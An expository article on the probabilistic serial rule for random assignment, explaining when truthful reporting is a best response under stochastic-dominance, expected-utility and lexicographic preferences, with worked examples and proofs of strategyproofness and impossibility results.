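# When truth-telling is a best response under the probabilistic serial rule with lexicographic preferences

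## The assignment problem, the eating procedure and the ways to compare lotteries

The probabilistic serial rule (PS) distributes indivisible objects among people by lottery, without using money. Each person submits a ranking of the objects, and the rule uses these rankings to calculate each person's probability of receiving each object. *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) introduced the rule to the study of such problems. Nobody who ranks the objects honestly would prefer another person's lottery, and no other way of assigning the probabilities would be better for everyone at once. But a person can sometimes get a better lottery by submitting a false ranking. Whether a false ranking helps depends on how that person compares lotteries and on whether one person may receive more than one object.

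### The assignment problem

Economists usually call the participants agents and the objects houses, even when the objects are something else. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez's *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments* lists campus housing, public housing, offices and parking spaces as applications. Chen and de Raaij's Harvard lecture notes, *Random Assignment* (2026), add the assignment of pupils who remain without a school after the earlier rounds of a school-choice process. There are n agents and m houses. Every agent ranks all the houses from best to worst without ties, and the houses have no preferences.

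Lotteries are used for fairness. If two agents have the same favourite house, any deterministic assignment denies it to at least one of them, and nothing in the rankings justifies choosing one over the other. A random draw treats them alike. The best-known method is random serial dictatorship, which puts the agents in a random order and lets each in turn take its best remaining house.

Random serial dictatorship and PS both use only rankings. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez give the practical reason that in most applications it is unrealistic to expect people to reveal how they feel about lotteries. As a result, the organiser does not learn how much better an agent's first choice is than its second. An agent who values the two almost equally and an agent who cares only about the first submit the same ranking and, if the other reports are the same, receive the same lottery.

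A random assignment is a matrix with one row per agent and one column per house. The entry in row i and column h is agent i's share of house h, meaning the probability that i receives h, and row i is agent i's lottery. When there are as many houses as agents, every row and column sums to 1. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that any such matrix is a weighted average of matrices that contain only zeros and ones, with a single 1 in each row and column. Each of these matrices describes a definite assignment of one house per agent. The organiser can therefore draw one of these assignments with probability equal to its weight, which gives every agent exactly the probabilities in its row.

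Chen and de Raaij describe how to find the weights by picking a definite assignment that uses only positive entries of the matrix, subtracting it with a weight equal to the smallest of those entries, and repeating on what remains. Each round turns at least one more entry into zero, so the process takes at most n² rounds.

Different lotteries over definite assignments can have the same matrix. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez give an example in which one lottery draws from sensible assignments and the other draws from assignments that the agents could all agree to improve. An agent who cares only about its own house has no reason to distinguish between two such lotteries, because its row of the matrix is the same for both, so the matrix is enough for questions about incentives.

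### The eating procedure

PS produces the matrix through an imaginary meal in which the agents eat the objects. *Two axiomatic approaches to the probabilistic serial mechanism* (Hashimoto, Hirata and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to earlier work by Crès and Moulin on a simpler model in which all agents share one ranking. The procedure works as follows.

1. Treat each house as one unit of probability, and start a clock at time 0.
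2. Let every agent eat from its best house among those with something left, all agents at the same speed of one unit of probability per unit of time.
3. When a house runs out, move the agents who were eating it to their best remaining house. The others carry on where they are.
4. Stop when nothing is left to eat. The amount that an agent has eaten of a house is its probability of receiving that house.

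A program can simulate the eating procedure in at most m discrete steps. At the current rate, a house with an amount r left and k agents eating it will run out in r/k units of time. At each step, the program advances time by the smallest of these values and updates the amounts left.

A small example, which Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2015), in *Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, adapted from Bogomolnaia and Moulin, has three agents and three houses:

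- agent 1 ranks h1, h2, h3
- agent 2 ranks h2, h1, h3
- agent 3 ranks h2, h3, h1

At the start, agent 1 eats h1 alone while agents 2 and 3 share h2. Two agents finish a unit in half the time, so h2 runs out at time 1/2, when agent 1 has eaten half of h1. Agent 2 then moves to its second choice, h1, and agent 3 to its second choice, h3. Agents 1 and 2 finish the remaining half of h1 at time 3/4, by which point agent 3 has eaten 1/4 of h3. Because h1 and h2 are now used up, agents 1 and 2 join agent 3 at h3, and the three share the remaining 3/4 of it, finishing at time 1.

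| Time | Agent 1 eats | Agent 2 eats | Agent 3 eats | House that runs out at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | h1 | h2 | h2 | h2 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | h1 | h1 | h3 | h1 |
| 3/4 to 1 | h3 | h3 | h3 | h3 |

Adding up what each agent has eaten gives the random assignment:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Agent 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

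Agent 1's lottery is (3/4, 0, 1/4). It has no chance of its second choice, h2, because h2 was fully eaten before agent 1 finished eating h1. The organiser can implement the matrix by randomising over only three deterministic assignments. Agents 1, 2 and 3 receive h1, h2 and h3, respectively, with probability 1/2; h1, h3 and h2 with probability 1/4; and h3, h1 and h2 with probability 1/4.

### Three ways to compare lotteries

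An agent's ranking of houses does not by itself determine which of two lotteries the agent prefers. Comparing lotteries requires extending the ranking to them, and the literature on PS mostly uses three extensions.

Under expected utility, the agent assigns each house a utility, higher for better houses, and prefers the lottery with the larger sum of utilities weighted by the share of each house. If u1, u2 and u3 are the utilities of its best, second and third house, a lottery (p1, p2, p3) is worth u1·p1 + u2·p2 + u3·p3.

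Stochastic dominance compares lotteries using only the agent's ranking of the houses, without utility numbers. One lottery dominates another if, for every k, it gives at least as large a total share of the agent's k best houses. In the example, agent 1's lottery gives it 3/4 of its best house and a total share of 3/4 across its two best. Agent 2's lottery, judged by agent 1's ranking, gives 1/4 of the best house and the same total share across the two best. Agent 1's lottery therefore dominates, because it gives more of the best house and just as much of the two best together.

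The two comparisons fit together. Write P1 for the share of the best house, P2 for the total share of the two best and P3 for the total of all three. Expected utility is then

(u1 − u2)·P1 + (u2 − u3)·P2 + u3·P3.

Both lotteries have the same total P3, so the last term cancels when the agent compares them. The differences u1 − u2 and u2 − u3 are positive for any utilities that agree with the ranking, so a lottery that is at least as large in both P1 and P2 is at least as good under all such utilities. Conversely, if a lottery has a smaller P2, for example, it is worse under utilities for which u2 − u3 is large enough relative to u1 − u2. One lottery therefore dominates another exactly when every expected-utility agent with that ranking finds it at least as good. The same argument works for any number of houses.

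Under the third extension, lexicographic preference, the agent prefers the lottery that gives it a larger share of its best house. If those shares are equal, it compares the shares of its second-best house, then its third-best, and so on until the shares differ. Aziz and colleagues call this the downward lexicographic relation, or DL, and other writers use LD.

Suppose an agent ranks h1, h2, h3 from best to worst and must choose between the lotteries L = (1/2, 0, 1/2) and M = (1/4, 3/4, 0). L gives a higher chance of the favourite house, but M gives no chance of the worst.

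- **Expected utility** can go either way. With utilities 10, 8 and 0 for the three houses, L is worth 5 and M is worth 8.5. With utilities 10, 2 and 0, L is still worth 5 and M only 4. If h1 is worth 1 and h3 is worth 0, the agent prefers M exactly when h2 is worth more than 1/3.
- **Stochastic dominance** gives no verdict. L has more of the best house, 1/2 against 1/4, but M has more of the two best together, 1 against 1/2.
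- **The lexicographic agent** prefers L, since 1/2 of h1 is more than 1/4. The 3/4 share of h2 never comes into it.

Stochastic dominance leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked. *Allocation of Divisible Goods under Lexicographic Preferences* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2012), which calls dominance "majorization", describes most lotteries as incomparable under it. The lexicographic order ranks every pair of different lotteries and never contradicts dominance. If one lottery dominates a different one, its running total of shares, counted from the best house down, is at least as large at every house. The two lotteries give equal shares of every house better than the first one on which they differ. The dominating lottery must therefore give a larger share of that first house, so a lexicographic agent prefers the dominating lottery.

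Cho (2013), in *Probabilistic Assignment*, describes a lexicographic agent as roughly the limit of expected-utility agents who value their houses at 1, α, α² and so on, as α shrinks towards zero. For the pair above, an agent with these utilities prefers L whenever α is below 1/2, so α need not be close to zero for the two kinds of agent to agree. Schulman and Vazirani point out that the lexicographic order is not continuous, so no continuous utility function over lotteries can represent it. For example, the lottery (1/2 + ε, 0, 1/2 − ε) beats (1/2, 1/2, 0) for every positive ε but loses to it when ε is zero.

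Cho also studies an upward lexicographic agent, who starts from the bottom of the ranking and wants the smallest possible share of the worst house. That agent prefers M to L. From here on, "lexicographic" alone means downward lexicographic.

### Reports and the three grades of strategyproofness

An agent's report is the ranking it submits. A misreport, or lie, is any report other than its true ranking. PS takes only the reports as input, and each agent's lottery depends on all of them. A report is a best response if, given what the others report, no other report would give the agent a lottery it prefers.

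Whether one lottery beats another depends on how the agent compares them, so the same report can be a best response for a lexicographic agent but not for an expected-utility agent with the same ranking. The requirement for a best response is mild under stochastic dominance, because a lottery that the agent cannot rank against the current one does not count as beating it. Aziz and colleagues observe that a lexicographic best response is always a best response under stochastic dominance. This is because a lottery that dominates another is also lexicographically better.

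A rule is strategyproof if truth-telling is a best response whatever the others report. This property has several versions of different strength because lotteries can be compared in several ways. Hosseini, Larson and Cohen (2015) formally define the strongest and the weakest in *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule*, and Cho defines a version for the lexicographic order.

| Grade | What holds for every lie, whatever the others report | What it rules out |
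|---|---|---|
| Strategyproof | The truthful lottery dominates or equals the lottery from the lie | A gain for any expected-utility agent |
| Lexicographically strategyproof | A lexicographic agent never prefers the lottery from the lie | A gain for a lexicographic agent |
| Weakly strategyproof | The lottery from the lie is never a different one that dominates the truthful one | A gain that every expected-utility agent with that ranking would accept |

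The first grade implies the second, because a lexicographic agent never prefers a lottery that the truthful one dominates or equals. The second implies the third, because a lexicographic agent would prefer any different lottery that dominates the truthful one. Neither converse holds in general.

Weak strategyproofness guarantees only that each lie that changes the agent's lottery lowers its expected utility under some utilities consistent with its ranking. These need not be the agent's actual utilities. The lie must lower the running total for at least one k, but it may raise the totals for all other k, and an agent whose utilities put most weight on those others will still want to lie. For this reason, PS fails the strongest grade even with three agents and three houses, where an agent who values its two best houses almost equally can gain by swapping them in its report. Random serial dictatorship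 meets the strongest grade because an agent's report does not affect which houses remain when its turn comes.

Schulman and Vazirani ask whether an agent can gain by lying when all the others are truthful, whereas the definitions in the table allow the others to report anything. A rule that passes the first test for all possible rankings also passes the second, because its outcome depends only on the reported rankings, and any ranking could be an agent's true one.

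### Two meanings of "more houses than agents"

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's setting has as many houses as agents. The n agents together eat n units per unit of time, so they finish all n houses at time 1, when each has eaten a total of one unit. With only m < n houses, they finish at time m/n, when each has eaten a total of m/n units.

When there are more houses than agents, every agent finishes eating one unit before the houses run out, so the procedure needs a stopping time. In the one-house version, eating stops at time 1. Each agent's shares sum to 1, nobody receives more than one house, and m − n units of housing remain uneaten. In the all-houses version, eating continues until every house is gone, at time m/n, and each agent has eaten m/n houses in total.

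The one-house and all-houses versions already differ with two agents and three houses. Suppose both agents rank the houses h1, h2, h3. They share h1 until time 1/2 and h2 until time 1. The one-house version stops there, so each agent holds the lottery (1/2, 1/2, 0) and h3 is unassigned. In the all-houses version they go on to share h3 until time 3/2, and each ends with (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Each agent's shares now sum to 3/2, which is the expected number of houses that agent receives. Because this sum exceeds 1, the shares are no longer the probabilities of mutually exclusive events. A fair coin toss can implement them by deciding which agent receives both h1 and h3 and which receives h2.

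Both versions are natural extensions of the original rule. The one-house version suits students who each need only one room, while the all-houses version suits two heirs who want to divide an entire estate. Hashimoto and colleagues use the one-house version and explicitly allow for a surplus of houses, ending the procedure when each agent has eaten exactly one unit. Aziz and colleagues use the all-houses version, which runs until time m/n. *Random assignment of multiple indivisible objects* (Kojima, 2009) proposes a generalised PS for problems in which each agent receives more than one object.

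Schulman and Vazirani use a still broader model, in which goods are divisible. Good j is available in amount q_j, agent i is to receive a total of r_i, and the amounts q_j and the totals r_i have the same sum. Agent i eats at speed r_i, so all agents finish at time 1. With one unit of every good and a total of m/n for every agent, this is the all-houses version with time rescaled. The arithmetic is the same whether an agent's share is read as a fraction of a good or as a probability of receiving it.

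Many papers do not state which version they use. Aziz and colleagues write that PS applies without modification when there are more houses than agents, which is true of the eating but leaves out the choice of when to stop. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, require only that the agents' fractions of each good sum to 1, which implies the all-houses version, though they do not name it. Hosseini and colleagues mix the two. They define a feasible assignment as one in which each agent's shares sum to 1, but their eating procedure runs until all objects are gone, and in their example with two agents and four objects, each agent's shares sum to 2.

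When there are more houses than agents, a reader can usually tell which version a paper uses by checking whether the rows or the columns of the matrices in its examples sum to 1. Both cannot hold, because the shares add up to n if every row sums to 1 and to m if every column does. The check is worth making before relying on any theorem about truth-telling, because Kojima's generalised rule, under which agents receive more than one object, is not even weakly strategyproof.

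## First check: how the agent compares lotteries

When there are as many houses as agents, a lexicographic agent never gains by lying under PS, but an expected-utility agent sometimes does. The three-agent example shows the difference. Agent 1 ranks h1, h2, h3, agent 2 ranks h2, h1, h3, and agent 3 ranks h2, h3, h1. When all three are truthful, agent 1 receives h1 with probability 3/4 and h3 with probability 1/4.

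### A lie that pays for some agents

Suppose agent 1 reports h2, h1, h3 instead. All three agents then start on h2 and finish it at time 1/3. Agents 1 and 2 move to h1 and finish it at time 5/6, by which point agent 3 has eaten half of h3. The three share the other half of h3 and finish at time 1. Agent 1 ends with (1/2, 1/3, 1/6).

Aziz and colleagues give agent 1 utilities of 7, 6 and 0 for h1, h2 and h3. The truthful lottery has expected utility 7 · 3/4 = 5.25, and the lottery from lying has 7 · 1/2 + 6 · 1/3 = 5.5. Agent 1 gains by lying, so PS is not strategyproof. A lexicographic agent with the same ranking would be worse off telling the same lie, because its share of h1 would fall from 3/4 to 1/2. Neither lottery stochastically dominates the other, since the lie lowers the share of the best house but raises the total share of the two best from 3/4 to 5/6. If h3 has utility 0, lying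 raises agent 1's expected utility exactly when the utility of h2 is more than 3/4 that of h1.

The extra share of the two best houses comes from agent 3. When agent 1 is truthful, agent 3 eats h2 until it runs out at time 1/2, then moves to h3, the house agent 1 wants least. If agent 1 also starts with h2, it runs out at time 1/3, and agent 3 gets a third of it instead of half. Agents 1 and 2 split the 1/6 difference equally, so each gets 1/12 more of h1 and h2 combined.

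Agent 1 can submit six different rankings. If the other two agents stay truthful, these produce only four different lotteries:

| Agent 1's report | Agent 1's lottery | Total share of h1 and h2 | Expected utility with 7, 6, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 h2 h3 (true) or h1 h3 h2 | (3/4, 0, 1/4) | 3/4 | 5.25 |
| h2 h1 h3 | (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | 5/6 | 5.50 |
| h2 h3 h1 | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | 1/2 | 3.17 |
| h3 h1 h2 or h3 h2 h1 | (1/4, 0, 3/4) | 1/4 | 1.75 |

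The truthful lottery dominates those in the last two rows, so h2 h1 h3 is the only lie that could benefit an expected-utility agent with this ranking.

Whether the lie works also depends on what the others report. If agents 2 and 3 both ranked the houses h1, h2, h3, agent 1 would receive (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) by telling the truth and (0, 2/3, 1/3) by reporting h2, h1, h3, so the truthful lottery would dominate. Aziz and colleagues observe that truth-telling is always optimal when all agents have the same ranking. They conclude that an agent who knows nothing about the others and wants the best worst-case outcome should be truthful.

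The lie also makes the assignment less efficient. Agent 1 now holds 1/3 of h2 and agent 2 holds 1/2 of h1, although agent 1 prefers h1 and agent 2 prefers h2. Both would be better off if agent 1 traded its 1/3 of h2 for 1/3 of h1. The PS assignment is efficient for the reported rankings, but not necessarily for the true ones.

### Bogomolnaia and Moulin's results on PS

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that PS is ordinally efficient, envy-free and weakly strategyproof when there are as many houses as agents.

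The proof of ordinal efficiency uses a test for possible trades, which Cho restates. In this test, an arrow runs from house g to house h if some agent prefers g to h but holds a positive share of h. An assignment is ordinally efficient exactly when the arrows form no cycle. If there were a cycle, the agents could pass small shares around it and all gain, as agents 1 and 2 could after the lie. When agents eat according to their true rankings, an agent who prefers g to h starts on h only after g has run out. An arrow from g to h therefore means that g runs out before h, so a cycle would require each house in it to run out before itself, which is impossible.

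Envy-freeness follows from the equal eating speeds. Take an agent's k best houses, and let T be the time at which the last of them runs out. The agent eats only these houses until then, so its total share of them is T. Nobody else can have eaten more than T by that time, and none of the k houses is left, so no other agent has a larger total share of them. This holds for every k, so the agent's lottery dominates or equals everyone else's, judged by its own ranking. Two agents with the same ranking must therefore receive the same lottery, a property called equal treatment of equals.

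This argument compares different agents in a single run of the procedure. It does not show that truth-telling is optimal, because a lie produces a different run, in which T may be later. For example, agent 1's lie delays the time by which both h1 and h2 are gone, from 3/4 to 5/6.

Balbuzanov's *Convex strategyproofness with an application to the probabilistic serial mechanism* summarises Bogomolnaia and Moulin's proof of weak strategyproofness, which compares a run where the agent tells the truth with a run where it lies. Let p be the agent's lottery from the truth and q its lottery from the lie, and let p_j and q_j be the shares of its j-th best house in each. The main step is a lemma that if p and q give equal shares of every house better than the j-th, then q_j cannot be larger than p_j.

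By the lemma, no lie can increase the agent's share of its best house. A truthful agent eats its best house from time 0 until the house runs out. If the agent starts with another house, the best house may last longer, but not by enough to make up for the lost time. In the example, agent 1 spends the first 1/3 of a unit of time on h2. This makes h1 last only 1/12 longer, so agent 1's share of h1 falls by 1/4.

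Now suppose that q dominates p. Then q1 is at least p1, and by the lemma it cannot be larger, so the two are equal. Dominance also requires q1 + q2 to be at least p1 + p2, so q2 is at least p2, and by the lemma these are equal too. Repeating the argument down the ranking shows that q and p are the same lottery, so no lie can produce a different lottery that dominates the truthful one.

The lemma gives more than weak strategyproofness. It implies that any lie that changes the agent's lottery gives the agent less of the first house on which the two lotteries differ. A lexicographic agent compares the lotteries only by that house, so PS is lexicographically strategyproof, as Cho and, independently, Schulman and Vazirani later proved.

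Weak strategyproofness also holds when there are fewer houses than agents, according to Aziz and colleagues. However, Balbuzanov notes that the extension of PS to rankings with ties is not even weakly strategyproof.

### Convex strategyproofness

Weak strategyproofness is a separate condition on each lie, so the utilities that make the truth better than a lie can differ from one lie to the next. A rule can therefore be weakly strategyproof even if some agent has a profitable lie whatever the agent's utilities are.

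Balbuzanov gives an example with three possible reports. I write out the share of the third house, which makes each row sum to 1:

| Report | Best house | Second-best house | Worst house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| First lie | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Second lie | 0.41 | 0 | 0.59 |

Neither lie gives a lottery that dominates the truthful one, since the first lowers the chance of getting the best house and the second lowers the chance of getting one of the best two. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the lies, the resulting lottery is (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), which does dominate the truthful one. So for any utilities that agree with the ranking, the coin toss gives higher expected utility than telling the truth, and at least one of the two lies must do so too.

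Convex strategyproofness excludes such cases. A rule has this property if, for every agent, true ranking and combination of reports by the others, truth-telling is a best response under at least one utility function that agrees with the ranking. Balbuzanov proves an equivalent definition: no random mixture of reports gives the agent a different lottery that dominates the truthful one. The property is stronger than weak strategyproofness and weaker than strategyproofness, which requires truth-telling to be a best response under every such utility function.

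PS is convexly strategyproof, and the proof uses the same lemma. If a mixture of reports dominated the truthful lottery, the average share of the best house across those reports would be at least p1. No single report can give more than p1, so every report in the mixture must give exactly p1. The same reasoning applies to each house down the ranking, so every report in the mixture must give the truthful lottery. In the three-agent example, utilities of 10, 2 and 0 make truth-telling optimal for agent 1. Its expected utility is 7.5 if it tells the truth and about 5.67 under the best lie that changes its lottery.

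Lexicographic strategyproofness implies the convex version as well as the weak one. An agent has finitely many possible lies, and each lie that changes its lottery gives the agent less of the first house on which the lotteries differ. If the agent's utilities fall steeply enough from one house to the next, that loss outweighs anything it gains on houses it ranks lower.

Balbuzanov also finds a symmetry between PS and random serial dictatorship. PS is envy-free but only convexly strategyproof, while random serial dictatorship is strategyproof but only convexly envy-free. Convex envy-freeness means that each agent has some utility function, consistent with its ranking, under which it likes its own lottery at least as much as anyone else's.

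### Downward and upward strategyproofness

Cho proved that if a rule accepts every ranking, it is strategyproof exactly when neither downward nor upward lexicographic agents can gain by lying. Upward lexicographic agents compare lotteries from the worst house up. The result is surprising because strategyproofness also covers every expected-utility agent between these two extremes.

With three houses, the result follows directly from the definitions. Dominance depends only on the share of the best house and the total share of the two best. If downward lexicographic agents cannot gain, no lie increases the share of the best house. If upward lexicographic agents cannot gain, no lie reduces the share of the worst house, so no lie increases the total share of the two best.

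With four or more houses, neither kind of agent looks first at the totals in the middle, so the proof needs another step. Cho shows that, for each of the three ways of comparing lotteries, only lies that swap two neighbouring houses in the ranking need checking. This also makes rules much easier to test. With 15 houses, an agent has more than a trillion possible reports, but for each set of reports by the others, only 15 lotteries need comparing, one from the truthful report and 14 from the swaps.

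If two neighbouring houses in a ranking are swapped, an agent with the original ranking and an agent with the swapped one still agree about all the houses above the pair. If the swap changed the share of any of those houses, one of the two agents, if downward lexicographic, would gain by submitting the other's ranking. Downward strategyproofness therefore keeps those shares fixed. The same argument from the bottom of the ranking shows that upward strategyproofness fixes the shares of all the houses below the pair. Only the shares of the two swapped houses can change, and the truthful report must give at least as much of the one the agent prefers. The truthful lottery therefore dominates or equals the one from the swap.

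The theorem can fail if a rule accepts only some rankings. In one of Cho's examples, agents may submit only h1 h2 h3 h4 or its reverse. An agent whose true ranking is h1 h2 h3 h4 receives (0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0) by reporting it and (0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2) by reporting the reverse. Both kinds of lexicographic agent prefer to tell the truth, which gives them a higher probability of the best house and a lower probability of the worst. But lying raises the total probability of getting one of the two best houses from 0.4 to 0.6, so an agent who values those two almost equally, and the others very little, would lie.

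PS fails only on the upward side. In the three-agent example, agent 1's lie cuts its chance of the worst house from 1/4 to 1/6, so an upward lexicographic agent gains. The gain can also come from a house higher up. Chen and de Raaij give an example with four agents and four houses:

- agent 1 ranks h1, h2, h3, h4
- agent 2 ranks h1, h3, h4, h2
- agents 3 and 4 rank h2, h3, h4, h1

Agent 1 receives (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4) if it reports truthfully and (1/3, 1/3, 1/12, 1/4) if it swaps h1 and h2. Its chance of getting its worst house is 1/4 either way. An upward lexicographic agent gains from the swap because its chance of getting its second-worst house, h3, falls from 1/4 to 1/12. A downward lexicographic agent loses because its chance of getting h1 falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

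### The impossibility from four agents on

Any rule that removes this weakness must give up something else. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that, with n agents, n houses and n at least 4, every strategyproof rule fails either ordinal efficiency or equal treatment of equals. *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* (Mennle and Seuken, 2016) restates the theorem with these sizes and explains why it needs at least four agents. With three or fewer, ordinal efficiency is the same as ex post efficiency, which requires only that the lottery never draws an assignment that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. Random serial dictatorship is ex post efficient, so it meets all three requirements at those sizes.

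With four agents it no longer does. In another example from Chen and de Raaij, agents 1 and 2 rank h1, h2, h3, h4, and agents 3 and 4 rank h2, h1, h3, h4. Random serial dictatorship gives each agent its favourite house with probability 5/12 and its second choice with probability 1/12. If agents 1 and 2 traded their shares of h2 for the others' shares of h1, all four would gain. This trade produces the PS assignment, which gives each agent its favourite with probability 1/2 and its second choice with probability 0.

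Mennle and Seuken prove a sharper version of the theorem. They break strategyproofness into three conditions on what happens when an agent swaps two neighbouring houses in its report:

- **Swap monotonicity:** either the agent's lottery stays the same, or its share of the house it moved up rises and its share of the house it moved down falls.
- **Upper invariance:** its shares of the houses ranked above the pair stay the same.
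- **Lower invariance:** its shares of the houses ranked below the pair stay the same.

The condition Cho derives for downward lexicographic strategyproofness is swap monotonicity plus upper invariance. The upward version replaces upper invariance with lower invariance. PS satisfies swap monotonicity and upper invariance but not lower invariance. Mennle and Seuken show that no mechanism can combine upper and lower invariance with ordinal efficiency and equal treatment of equals, even if swap monotonicity is not required.

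The proof starts with four agents who all rank the houses h1, h2, h3, h4. Equal treatment gives each agent 1/4 of every house. If agent 4 then swaps h3 and h4 in its ranking, upper invariance keeps its shares of h1 and h2 at 1/4. Ordinal efficiency requires its remaining 1/2 to come entirely from h4, since otherwise it could trade some h3 for another agent's h4. Similar steps lead by two routes to the same set of rankings, in which agents 1 and 2 rank h1, h2, h3, h4, agent 3 ranks h1, h2, h4, h3 and agent 4 ranks h1, h4, h2, h3. One route requires agent 3's share of h3 to be 1/6 and the other requires it to be at most 1/12, so no rule can satisfy both.

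The contradiction also arises with more agents and houses. If a fifth agent is added whose favourite is a new fifth house, and the other four rank that house last, then under ordinal efficiency the new agent gets the new house with certainty. The other four agents are left with the original problem.

PS protects downward lexicographic agents, but Mennle and Seuken show that no similar rule protects upward ones when there are four or more agents. Specifically, no rule can combine swap monotonicity, lower invariance and ordinal efficiency with three further properties of PS: the names of the agents do not matter, the names of the houses do not matter, and an agent cannot change the others' lotteries without changing its own.

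The original impossibility depends on comparing lotteries by stochastic dominance. Cho points out that it disappears if strategyproofness is required only for downward lexicographic agents, because PS then meets all three requirements. Cho also proves that an assignment is efficient for lexicographic agents of either kind exactly when it is ordinally efficient, so the efficiency requirement is no easier to meet.

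Restricting agents' rankings is less helpful. Rankings are single-peaked if the houses can be placed in a line so that each agent likes houses less the further they lie from its favourite in either direction. Chang and Chun (2016), in *Probabilistic assignment of indivisible objects when agents have single-peaked preferences*, find that the three requirements remain incompatible even if all agents have single-peaked rankings with the same favourite house.

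Strategyproofness also conflicts with stronger forms of fairness. *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014) shows that a strategyproof rule cannot be envy-free and meet even the weaker efficiency requirement of ex post efficiency. Random serial dictatorship satisfies strategyproofness, ex post efficiency and equal treatment of equals, and for a long time it was unknown whether it is the only rule that does. *On constrained efficiency of strategy proof random assignment* (2025) shows that other rules have all three properties and give agents different lotteries.

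## Second check: how much one agent may receive

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved their lemma for n agents who each receive one of n houses. Schulman and Vazirani extend the guarantee for lexicographic agents to many other quantities, provided that no agent receives more in total than the supply of the scarcest good. Without that condition, even a lexicographic agent can gain by lying.

### The theorem

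In Schulman and Vazirani's model of divisible goods, q_j is the supply of good j, and r_i is both the total amount agent i is to receive and its eating speed, so all agents finish at time 1. Total supply may exceed total demand. If supply falls short, the organiser first scales down every r_i by the same factor to make them equal. They call this rule the Synchronized Greedy mechanism.

The rule is lexicographically strategyproof if the smallest supply is at least as large as the largest total that any agent receives:

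min q_j ≥ max r_i.

Suppose three laboratories share three machines, each available for 10 hours a week, and are entitled to 6, 8 and 10 hours. No laboratory receives more hours than a single machine offers, so the condition holds, and a laboratory with lexicographic preferences cannot gain by misreporting its ranking. The theorem allows the laboratories to eat at different speeds, here in the ratio 6 : 8 : 10.

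### The proof

Agent 1 is the possible liar, and the other agents may report anything, as long as their reports stay fixed. The proof compares a truthful run of the procedure, in which agent 1 reports its true ranking, with a lying run, in which it reports something else. In both runs, only the goods that agent 1 eats matter, because it immediately skips any good that has run out before it gets there.

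**The sacrificed good.** Let B be the best good that agent 1 eats in the truthful run but asks for later in the lying run. Schulman and Vazirani say that the agent "sacrifices" B. If there is no such good, agent 1 eats the same goods in the same order in both runs, so the lie changes nothing. Otherwise, let s be the time at which agent 1 starts eating B in the truthful run. The two runs are identical until s, because agent 1 eats the same goods in the same order and the others' reports are the same. In the lying run, agent 1 then eats something else and reaches B later than s, or never.

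Any good that runs out before B in the truthful run runs out no later in the lying run. Suppose some of these goods run out later in the lying run, and let D be the one among them that runs out first in the truthful run. Any agent who eats D in the truthful run starts on it only after all the goods it ranks higher have run out. Those goods run out before D, so by the choice of D they run out no later in the lying run, and the agent starts on D no later than in the truthful run. This also holds for agent 1, because if it eats D in the truthful run, it does so before B, when it has not yet departed from its truthful order. Everyone who ate D in the truthful run therefore has at least as much time to eat it, so D runs out no later in the lying run, which is a contradiction.

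**Goods better than B.** Agent 1 starts on B at time s in the truthful run because every good it prefers to B has run out by then. The lying run is identical up to time s, so those goods are gone there too, and agent 1 has eaten the same amount of each. The lie therefore cannot raise its share of any good better than B. Schulman and Vazirani reach this conclusion slightly differently, arguing that a larger share of a better good would require that good to last longer in the lying run, which the previous step rules out.

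We still have to show that agent 1 gets strictly less of B by lying. Let T be the time when B runs out in the truthful run. If B lasts until time 1, agent 1 eats it from time s until time 1 in the truthful run. In the lying run, agent 1 starts eating B later and must still stop at time 1, so it gets less.

The proof needs the condition on q_j and r_i only in the case where B runs out before time 1. In the truthful run, agent 1 eats B at speed r_1 from s until T, which is less than one unit of time, so it eats less than r_1. Since r_1 is at most q_B, the supply of B, another agent must also have been eating B.

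The step about goods that run out before B shows that these other eaters start on B no later in the lying run than in the truthful one. If B runs out by time T in the lying run, agent 1 gets less of it than in the truthful run because agent 1 started later. If B lasts beyond T, the other eaters have by then eaten at least as much of it as they did in the whole truthful run. What remains, plus anything agent 1 has already eaten of B, is therefore at most agent 1's truthful share. The others are still eating B and take part of the remainder, so agent 1 again gets strictly less.

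So B is the first good on which the two allocations differ, and agent 1 gets less of it by lying. A lexicographic agent therefore prefers the truthful allocation, regardless of how lying changes its shares of the goods ranked below B.

In the three-agent example used earlier, Agent 1 ranks h1, h2, h3 but reports h2, h1, h3, so the sacrificed good is h1.

| | Truthful run | Lying run |
|---|---|---|
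| Agent 1 starts on h1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| h2 runs out | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 starts on h1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2's share of h1 by time 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| h1 runs out | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| Agent 1's final share of h1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The lie makes h2 run out sooner, so agent 2 moves to h1, agent 1's favourite house, earlier than it would have if agent 1 had told the truth. Agent 1 also starts on h1 later.

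The sacrificed good need not be the agent's favourite. In Chen and de Raaij's example with four agents, agent 1 ranks h1, h2, h3, h4 and truthfully receives (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4). If it instead reports h1, h4, h3, h2, nothing changes before time 1/2, so it still gets half of h1 and none of h2. At time 1/2 it starts eating h4, while the other three agents finish h3. Its lottery becomes (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), so the sacrificed house is h3, its third choice.

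### The condition applies to each agent separately

Although the theorem refers to the largest r_i, the proof uses only the liar's own total, so the other agents may receive any amount. If one laboratory's entitlement rises from 10 hours to 12, the theorem no longer guarantees that truth-telling is that laboratory's best response, but the laboratories with 6 and 8 hours still have no profitable lie. Schulman and Vazirani's version for groups of liars similarly compares the smallest supply with the group's combined total.

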